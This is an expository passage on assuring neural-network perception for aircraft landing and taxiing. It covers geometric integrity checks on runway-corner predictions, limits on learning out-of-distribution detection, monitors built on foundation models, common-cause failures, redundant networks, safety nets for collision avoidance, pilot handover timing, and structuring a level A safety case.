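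The landing system uses an adapted form of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether all the measured distances are consistent with one position. The landing system uses the runway corners instead of satellites.

As explained earlier, the network outputs a standard deviation $\sigma$ with each predicted corner coordinate $\mu$. If the true coordinate is $y$, the quantity that training minimises is, up to a constant,

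$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

If the error is 4 pixels, the loss is 8.0 for a predicted deviation of 1 pixel, 1.9 for 4 pixels, and 2.8 for 16 pixels. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's predicted deviation matches its typical error.

The check then has four steps:

1. A solver finds the pose that best fits the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with large deviations.
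2. Software calculates where the real corners would appear in the image from that pose.
3. It measures the remaining differences $r$ between these positions and the predicted ones, and adds up their squares relative to the predicted deviations:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left( \frac{r_{x,k}^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2} + \frac{r_{y,k}^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2} \right)$$

4. It rejects the whole set of corners if $T$ is above a threshold.

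The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal errors. The eight corner coordinates outnumber the unknowns in the pose by two, so the distribution has two degrees of freedom. The probability that $T$ exceeds a value $t$ by chance is therefore $e^{-t/2}$. The developer sets the threshold at 9.2 to reject one good prediction in 100, or at 27.6 to reject one in a million.

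This check does not need the correct answer, so it can run on every image in flight. $T$ also rises sharply if the network badly misplaces a corner but is overconfident and predicts a tiny deviation for it, because the misfit is then large relative to the deviation. A misfit of 20 pixels in one coordinate adds 400 to $T$ if the predicted deviation is 1 pixel, but only 4 if it is 10 pixels. A separate limit on the predicted deviation could catch many of the cases in which the network is uncertain.

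Valentin and colleagues tested the check on images from the LARD dataset. The mean corner error was about 0.8 pixels. The predicted deviations were slightly too small, and widening them by about 20 percent would have calibrated them on the validation images. On ordinary predictions, $T$ closely followed the theoretical distribution. In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, so the researchers introduced an error of the same size into the corner positions for every validation image. The resulting values of $T$ were clearly separate from the ordinary ones.

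This is good evidence that the check detects a large error at one end of the runway. The study doesn't report a detection rate or test smaller errors. The team split the images at random, so many validation images probably showed runways that were also in the training set. The study also doesn't test haze, glare or real camera images, where both the errors and the predicted deviations may differ.

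The check can miss corner errors that are consistent with each other. If every corner moves 20 pixels to the left, the solver can account for the shift almost perfectly by changing its estimate of the aircraft's heading, and $T$ stays small. If the network puts all four corners on a parallel runway of the same size, they fit a pose far to one side of the true one. Corners placed on a taxiway with different proportions might fail the check, but the difference would be hard to measure from far away. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as corner errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

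Even unrelated errors are partly hidden, because the solver can absorb six of the eight independent ways in which the corners can move. If all eight coordinates have random errors of similar size relative to their deviations, on average only a quarter of the total squared error contributes to $T$, and the rest shifts the estimated pose. This is one reason the protection levels that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculated for a single undetected bad corner were so large.

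More redundancy would expose more errors. If inertial sensors supplied the aircraft's orientation, the solver would have only three unknowns, and five eighths of a random error would contribute to $T$. The check would then detect much of a uniform shift to the left, because moving the aircraft sideways shifts the near corners further than the far ones. Comparing the position estimated from the camera image with an independent estimate could reveal a landing on the wrong parallel runway, if the runways are farther apart than the two estimates' combined error.

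### Can any algorithm learn to detect the unfamiliar?

A geometric check works because engineers know the shape of the runway in advance. A general out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has to learn to recognize unfamiliar images from familiar ones alone, and there are mathematical limits to how well it can do this.

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), define success as follows. An algorithm $A$ receives $n$ familiar images $S$ and produces a detector. $D$ is a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images that the detector might face, and $R_D$ is its average error on that mixture. The problem is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

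$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[ R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h) \right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every mixture $D$ in a given collection, where $h$ ranges over the available detectors. In other words, with enough familiar images the algorithm must come close to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar images turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm trained only on familiar images can learn the best detector for every possible mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, because the two kinds can overlap. For example, thin haze may appear in some training images and also at the edge of a wildfire. The best decision about a slightly hazy image depends on how often each occurs in service, and images from ordinary days don't show how often wildfires occur.

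Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors of limited complexity, the task can be impossible even when no image could come from both sources. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the result is still negative without the limit on complexity and with the required number of images allowed to vary from case to case. However many familiar images the algorithm has, unfamiliar ones may lie in the gaps between them. Postponing the choice of threshold does not help either, because *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks images.

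The positive results need extra assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar image is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept every image within $\tau$ of a training image and reject the rest. This never accepts an unfamiliar image, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. But if familiar images varied evenly in 20 independent ways, over a range ten times as wide as $\tau$ in each, covering them would take more than 10²⁰ training images. Detection is also learnable without such a gap if the sources of familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth distribution.

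For landing, the assumption of a gap is plausible for gross changes, such as a dead sensor or a night image in a system designed for daylight. It is much less plausible for smoke, because smoke can thicken gradually from clear air. These theorems describe the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are less difficult. But the theory does not support the claim that one detector will recognise any unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues advise designing different algorithms for different situations.

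### Detectors built on large pretrained models

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why common detectors fail in practice. Most of them measure how far the network's internal features for an image are from those for the training images, or how uncertain the network is about its answer. Neither is a measure of whether the image came from a different source than the training images.

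A typical feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance. If $e$ is the list of features of a new image, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features normally vary, the distance is

$$\min_c\, (e-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu_c)$$

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used this distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. A runway network trained without images of quarry roads may likewise lack features that distinguish them from runways.

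Larger models trained on far more images should have richer features, and they do help. To estimate how much error remains, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier wrongly ranked more than 5 percent of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although a more complex classifier might reduce it somewhat. The landing network that Valentin and colleagues used in 2026 came from the same DINOv2 family.

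They also point out that training a network to cope with a change can make the change harder to detect. Developers train a network to give the same output in haze as in clear air, so a monitor that uses the network's features may fail to detect the haze. This is harmless while the predictions are right, and forcing the network to respond to such changes can be worse. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to give uncertain predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images, it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures fell by more than 10 percent.

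A separate model can avoid this conflict. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used pretrained models only as monitors. Their software converts every training image into features, fits a distribution to them, and flags a new image if its features are improbable under that distribution. The simplest version measures the angle between the new image's features and the average of the training features. They tested four pretrained models and five ways of modelling the features on road scenes with unexpected objects, bad weather or both. The approach detected unfamiliar scenes better than existing methods, and discarding the flagged images improved the results of a network that labels road scenes.

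This is encouraging for landing because the monitor does not depend on what the landing network learned. However, it still rejects images without checking whether the landing network can handle them. The choice of pretrained model also matters. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), DINOv2 beat five others by a large margin without further training, but the models still failed on some images.

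Detection results depend heavily on how hard the test is. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 photographs that people had originally assigned to one of 1,000 standard classes but that show something else, such as a fish labelled as an electric ray. It set each detector to accept 95 percent of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images the detector also accepted. With the best of 21 detection methods for each test, one strong classifier accepted 1.2 percent of the unfamiliar images in an older test with plants, but 65.0 percent of the new ones. The best result for any conventional classifier on the new images was 64.4 percent, using DINOv3 with 6.7 billion parameters.

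Models trained on pictures and captions did better when the researchers supplied names of things outside the 1,000 classes. The best model accepted about 51 percent of the unfamiliar images when the names were generated by a language model, and 6 percent when they were the correct names of the objects in the test. Its features were therefore good enough to separate most of the images when it was given the correct names. A landing monitor could use names such as "river", "motorway" or "solar farm", but this would mainly help with objects that engineers had thought of.

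These photographs are unusually difficult because people had already confused them with familiar classes. None of these studies used landing images, and smoke in a landing image may be easier to detect than the unfamiliar subjects of these photographs. But at this setting, even a detector that caught every unfamiliar image would be a nuisance, because it would also reject 5 percent of familiar images. At six images a second, that means a false alarm about every three seconds.

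### What detection rate can a safety case claim?

A developer can measure how often a monitor rejects good predictions, because ordinary images are plentiful. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that there is no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate for advanced detectors of this kind. Measuring one would require a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. A test can show that one detector beats another on certain fog images, but not what share of all future unfamiliar images either would catch.

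Simple checks on named conditions can earn credit in a safety calculation. In the paper's example, half of the situations outside a road vehicle's intended use occur because it has left Germany, and a location check detects 99 percent of those. The check alone detects at least 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5 percent, of all situations outside the intended use. An ODD monitor for landing could earn credit in the same way if flight records showed how often aircraft leave the approach cone. A team could also estimate a detection rate for fog from enough independent foggy approaches. For conditions that nobody has listed, the cautious assumption is that the monitor detects none, although it may well detect some.

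## Can a system be safe when its network is not fully assured?

If nobody can prove what share of unforeseen errors a monitor will catch, designers have to assume that it will miss some wrong predictions. They can limit the harm by giving the network a narrow task, combining it with conventional components and other sensors, and providing a safe fallback, such as abandoning the landing.

In the Xwing landing system that Durand and colleagues describe, the network only finds the runway corners. Conventional software tracks the corners between frames and calculates the aircraft's pose. A health monitor then checks that the network's confidence is high, that the runway is the expected one, that the corners fit together geometrically and that the estimated position has not suddenly jumped. The system also compares the result with estimates from the instrument landing system (ILS), GPS and inertial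 sensors.

Because of these layers, the detector is allowed to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000. The limits in the same illustrative hazard table are one in a billion approaches for an erroneous pitch angle and one in 10 million for an erroneous latitude. The table has no separate entry for a misplaced runway, which is more dangerous than a missed one.

The checks around the network need stronger evidence than the network does. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps machine learning out of these checks because a learned check might be impossible to verify. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) uses diversity and several layers of defence to reduce the trust needed in any one learned component. The layers reduce it less if they fail at the same time.

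### When the network and its monitor fail together

Suppose a network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, and its monitor misses one error in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through on one approach in a million. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{network fails})$$

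The last term is the monitor's miss rate on approaches where the network is wrong, which may be much higher than its average miss rate.

For example, suppose one approach in 1,000 has strong glare. In glare, the network fails half the time and the monitor misses half of all errors. In other conditions, both rates are one in 2,000. Averaged over all approaches, each component still has a failure rate of about one in 1,000, as before. But even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, the chance that both fail is

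$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.0005 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.00025$$

When the network fails, the monitor now misses the error 25 percent of the time. Missed errors therefore occur on one approach in 4,000, which is 250 times the original estimate.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Nearly all of the remaining risk is in glare, so making the monitor perfect in clear weather would barely change the total. A radio-based check that missed only one error in 1,000 in glare would bring the risk back to about one in a million. A second component is therefore most valuable if it works in the conditions where the first fails.

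The conditional miss rate is hard to measure because it can only be measured when the network fails. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of failures takes about 300 independent failures with no misses, or about 300,000 approaches at this failure rate. A simulator can supply failures faster, but they have to resemble the ones that occur in flight. Without such evidence, a cautious assessor would give the monitor no credit. The three simple monitors that Dario and colleagues combined missed about half of the errors on ordinary images, a miss rate that would only halve the risk.

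### Two networks that check each other

A second network is an obvious candidate for an independent check. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that includes one and is designed for assurance level C, the middle level. The system reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxies. It could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft were about to pass a holding position without permission.

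Two networks process the images in parallel. A conventional monitor forwards the first network's output only if the second detects the same type of sign in roughly the same place. The team tried to make the networks fail differently by using different architectures, programming languages and developers. It trained one network on images from the FlightGear simulator and the other on images from X-Plane.

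The monitor requires the two predicted boxes to have an overlap score of at least 0.32, a threshold the team chose to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. Two boxes of equal size still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width. That may be good enough to warn about a sign, but it would be far too loose for locating runway corners. The team also does not report how often both networks make the same mistake, which is the figure that matters most for safety.

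The two networks could plausibly make the same mistakes because the same written requirements apply to both sets of images. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day: dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk. Night is not listed, so using two simulators does not ensure that either set includes signs in the dark.

The redundancy also replaces some missing certification evidence. Of the 23 objectives the team analysed for level C, it met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final flight code. It justified the other five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. These five include tracing requirements and measuring structural coverage, the main difficulties with learned weights. This justification is only as strong as the evidence that the networks fail independently, and EASA's current guidance does not let developers lower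 assurance levels this way inside a learned component.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel had already built a level D version, which reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. They selected about 500 synthetic images and added about 50 real frames from online videos. Level D depends mainly on testing against requirements, so they could meet its objectives without explaining the network's weights.

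A third version, for fully autonomous taxiing, would need level A or B, and the team has not built it. Dmitriev and colleagues still planned to study statistical measures of data quality, the networks' stability and robustness, and OOD detection. The third version would also need far more data. One of their dataset summaries lists 552 images, including 48 in snow. Even if all 48 were independent test images, a perfect score would only show that the failure rate in snow is probably below 6 percent.

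### Safety nets

For some functions, a designer can correct every error the network makes on a fixed set of inputs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*) did this for collision avoidance software, which tells pilots how to manoeuvre away from another aircraft.

The newest collision avoidance system, ACAS X, takes its advice from tables that engineers calculate in advance. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can compress the tables, but it gets some entries wrong. A safety net stores the corrections:

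1. Engineers divide each input, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, into fixed values that form a grid.
2. They train networks to reproduce the table's advice at every grid point.
3. They run the networks at every point and compare the results with the table.
4. They save the correct advice for every point where a network is wrong.
5. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest grid point. It uses the saved advice if there is any, and otherwise the network's.

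The team tested two simplified systems. For horizontal turns, the networks were right at 99.65 percent of about 2.15 million points, so roughly 7,500 points needed corrections. The whole system took up less than 5 MiB. For climbs and descents, the networks were right at 97.77 percent of about 36 million points. The corrections took up nearly all of that system's 223 MiB.

The safety argument does not depend on the network's accuracy, since a less accurate network only requires more corrections. The design also removes most of the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because a simple range check can detect any input outside the grid.

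The guarantee shows only that the system gives the same advice as the table at the nearest grid point, not that the table's advice is right. Rounding to that point can also matter, because grid points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and 8,000 feet apart at the longest distances. The horizontal system in the test fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and its grid has 53,792 points for each part of the table. A grid for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion.

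Christensen and colleagues studied only collision avoidance. To use their method for another function, engineers would need a few bounded numerical inputs that they can divide into a manageable grid, and a trusted way to calculate the right answer at every grid point. The calculation can be slow, as long as engineers can finish it before flight.

### Why landing is harder

Landing from camera images fails both tests. One taxiing network uses images of only 8 × 16 pixels, but if each pixel has 256 brightness levels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Engineers could not check them all, and most would look like random noise.

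The lack of a reference answer is the deeper problem. In collision avoidance, the right advice existed before anyone trained the network. But if no conventional method can reliably find the runway corners in an image, engineers have nothing to compare the network's output with on a new scene, and the aircraft has no equivalent program to fall back on.

Conventional software can still check the network's answer against other sensors, but an ILS signal accurate enough to expose every dangerous camera error could guide the landing by itself. If the camera is there for airports without ILS or for times when GPS is jammed, the best check is unavailable.

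Less accurate sensors can catch some of the errors. An airliner's inertial system typically drifts by up to about a nautical mile per hour, or roughly 30 m in a minute. If GPS failed a minute before touchdown, the inertial estimate could still reveal a sudden 200 m jump in the camera-based position estimate. It might miss a sideways error of 15 m, which could put the aircraft near the edge of the runway.

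### Handing over to the pilot

When the checks reject the camera's guidance, the pilot can continue by eye or with other instruments, or go around (climb away and try again), but either option takes time. An airliner flying at 70 m/s on a three-degree path descends about 3.7 m every second, so from a height of 60 m it reaches the ground in about 16 seconds. Suppose the monitor takes 3 seconds to confirm a problem, the pilot takes 5 to understand and act, and the aircraft takes another 3 to stop descending. The aircraft would then stop descending about 20 m above the ground. If the problem appeared at 30 m, the aircraft would touch down before the descent could be stopped.

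A pilot can also fail to see what the camera misses. During Daedalean's flight tests, FAA pilots could still see a runway at dusk that the system had missed, so they would have been a good backup. But in thick fog, the pilot may see no more than the camera does. A second approach in the same fog or glare may fail in the same way, so the aircraft needs another source of guidance or enough fuel to divert.

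Frequent false alerts make the pilot a weaker safeguard. Suppose the camera system makes a dangerous error on one approach in 10,000, and the monitor catches 99 percent of these errors but gives a false alert on 1 percent of approaches. Pilots would then see about 100 false alerts for every real alert. If they came to ignore one alert in five, the share of dangerous errors that nobody corrected would rise from 1 percent to about 21 percent. Christensen and colleagues note that the existing collision avoidance system, TCAS II, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

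An automatic go-around would remove the pilot's delay, but the aircraft would abandon one good approach in every 100. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce that rate but let more errors through.

Errors are easier to recover from during taxiing because the aircraft can stop. The level C sign classifier is also only a backup for the pilot, who is already watching for signs. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a version that warns the pilot first and brakes only if the pilot does not react. A missed sign is then dangerous only if the pilot misses it too, and the pilot can override an unnecessary stop.

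### Putting the argument together

A regulator would want to see how these pieces combine into a case that the aircraft is safe. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents FAA-sponsored research on the structure of such a case for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The system is assigned level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

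Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter is supposed to reject images unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading error. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The argument uses three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe methods for supporting these properties, so the third column of the table suggests where the methods in earlier sections could help.

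| Property | What the developer must show | Possible evidence | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do | Reviews of the requirements, the operating conditions and the training data | Whether the list of operating conditions is complete |
| Correctness | The system meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions | Independent test images, edge-case searches, proofs of robustness | Whether the tests represent real operations |
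| Innocuity | Anything in the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect | Inspection of internal features, monitors, comparison between units | Whether engineers have found every way the network could cause harm |

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because engineers cannot pick out its unnecessary parts as they can with ordinary code. Paul and colleagues instead ask developers to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then write a requirement to address each one. Each requirement can apply to the network's own unit or to a component that receives its output.

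They consider three kinds of failure. For errors caused by slight distortions of the image, they require training data that include every known natural variation that could affect the output. This is a weak safeguard by itself, because a network can train on a variation without learning to handle it, and the requirement doesn't cover unknown variations. For OOD images, they rely on the input filter. Rejecting an image prevents a wrong estimate but leaves that unit with no estimate, and losing all three units would itself be catastrophic.

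The third kind is a wrong answer on an ordinary image, which the unit cannot recognise. Here the flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The danger of waiting depends on the length of a cycle, which the requirement does not specify. At 60 m/s with a heading error of 2 degrees, an aircraft drifts sideways at about 2 m per second. Ten cycles of 0.1 seconds would allow 2 m of drift, but ten cycles of one second would allow 21 m, nearly half the width of a 45 m runway.

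This rule also detects only disagreement, so it does not trigger if two or all three units make the same mistake. The study describes a single small network, trained on simulated images from a camera on the right wing, and its listed requirements do not include using different networks in the three units. On test images, the network's average squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. Three copies of it could all become unreliable after sunset, and the study does not analyse causes that affect all three cameras.

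The argument does not require interpretability tools, and Paul and colleagues leave open whether it could include some explanation of a network's design. The tools would be most useful for adding to the list of possible failures. If engineers found a network relying on a shortcut, they could write a requirement against it. If they found no shortcuts, they would still have to judge whether the list was complete, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for a real-world system.

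The case would also need answers to three questions that Paul and colleagues leave open: how to define an abnormal image for the filter, how to test whether a complex dataset is representative, and how to estimate a network's failure probability as engineers do for an ordinary sensor. Without that probability, nobody can calculate how much the other two cameras need to contribute.
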